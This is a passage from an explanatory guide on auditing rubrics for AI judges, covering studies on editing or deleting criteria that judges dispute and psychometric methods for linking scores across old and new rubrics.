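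The control edits produced slightly better agreement with people than the targeted edits on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. The interval for each difference includes zero, so the differences may be due to chance, but they don't support using judge agreement as the goal.

On SummEval, editing the disputed criteria made Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more consistent between runs but made Opus less consistent. Gemini changed its score between runs 10.2% of the time with the original rubric and 5.1% with the edited one, while the rate for Opus rose from 8.6% to 11.3%.

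### Why disagreement can't settle the meaning

Judges might disagree about the criterion "The reply tells the customer how to get a return label". Of 100 replies, 30 might only mention that labels are under "My Orders". If half the judges pass these 30 and half fail them, and all the judges are right about the other 70, each judge would be right on 85 replies on average.

An editor could add "Naming the page is enough" or "The reply must list the steps" to the rubric. Either sentence would make the judges agree on all 100 replies. But if the shop meant the first, adding it would make every judge right on all 100, while adding the second would make every judge right on only 70. Agreement between judges can't show which one the shop meant, so someone has to ask the shop.

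This is a plausible explanation for the SummEval result, though Han and Kim didn't test it directly. They recommend using judges to find ambiguous criteria, then using the original instructions or a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

The study has several limits. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, so the study may have favored wording that Claude interprets consistently. The editor made only one attempt at each criterion. On HealthBench, it changed only five of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the test cases, and none received examples. The researchers also changed some details of their plan before the main run, and they list every change. Failing to detect a change doesn't prove there was none. On SummEval, the interval runs from a loss of almost 0.04 to a gain of about 0.02 in agreement with humans.

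### Deleting the criteria that judges dispute

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal but delete disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. They give each criterion a measurability score:

measurability = (1 + responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + all responses)

The strictest version keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. If the judges agree on nine of ten responses, the criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays. If they agree on seven, it scores 8/12, or 0.67, and is removed. A criterion tested on only two responses can't score above 0.75, so it is removed even if the judges agree on both. The method needs at least three judges to be informative.

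On a legal benchmark, deleting criteria raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This gain is larger than any in Han and Kim's study, but it is a different kind of gain because the 0.743 covers only the remaining criteria, so kappa can rise even if no verdict on them has changed. Measurability also correlated only weakly with human agreement on that benchmark (0.13).

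On two sets of financial tasks, the method deleted more than half of the criteria, keeping 286 of 624 in one and 81 of 195 in the other. If it deleted politeness from the headphones rubric, the judges might agree more, but a rude reply could earn full marks. Before deleting a criterion, the auditor should ask whether the shop cares about it. If it does, better examples or human raters are safer than deletion. To check whether the shorter rubric still captures what people value, the auditor can compare total scores under both rubrics with people's overall ratings of the same responses.

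### Linking old and new scores

Once the shop adopts a new rubric, a rise from 0.66 to 0.72 may come from better replies or from the edit. AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* distinguishes accommodations, which keep what a test measures and so leave scores comparable, from modifications, which change what it measures and may make scores no longer comparable.

Fixing a typo in the headphones rubric shouldn't affect comparisons between old and new scores. Clarifying a criterion may raise or lower scores, though the rubric still measures the same quality. Adding a penalty for padding changes what counts as a good reply, so old and new totals measure different things.

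When both rubrics measure the same quality, the shop can link their scores by using both to score the same sample of replies. Testing programs do something similar, called trend scoring, when they reuse a question in a later year. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe how later raters rescore a sample of earlier answers to show whether scoring has become stricter or more lenient. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that the difference between the earlier and later raters' average scores determines the size of the adjustment.

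Suppose 200 shared replies average 0.72 under the old rubric and 0.66 under the new one. The simplest link adds 0.06 to every new score. If the scores are also more spread out under one rubric, a linear link is better:

old-scale score = old mean + (old SD / new SD) × (new score − new mean)

SD is the standard deviation. If it is 0.16 under the old rubric and 0.20 under the new one, a new score of 0.80 becomes 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.83 on the old scale. Adding the 0.06 difference between the means would give 0.86. The shop can also convert its pass mark, so an old mark of 0.70 becomes about 0.635 on the new scale.

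An unrepresentative shared sample can distort the link. Suppose 90% of the shop's replies get high scores and the new rubric lowers only the low scores, each by 10 points. A sample with equal numbers of high and low scores would show an average drop of 5 points, when the real average drop is 1 point. Weighting the sample to match the real mix corrects this average. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that how the sample is chosen can also distort exact agreement and t-statistics. Reweighting corrects their expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

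The shop should score the sample again with the old rubric instead of relying on stored scores. Otherwise an update to the judge could look like an effect of the edit. Replies chosen for their low stored scores also include some that the judge underrated by chance, and their scores would tend to rise on any rescoring.

Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, found large errors when they linked two versions of a test through written answers that nobody had rescored. Using one rescorer gave similar results to using two, but the converted scores still tended to be too high for weak test takers and too low for strong ones. An auditor should therefore check the link separately for low- and high-scoring replies.

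If the old and new rubrics rank replies very differently, no formula can make their scores comparable. The shop should then start a new series and report both scores for the shared sample. If it has kept its old replies, it can instead rescore them all with the new rubric, so no conversion is needed.
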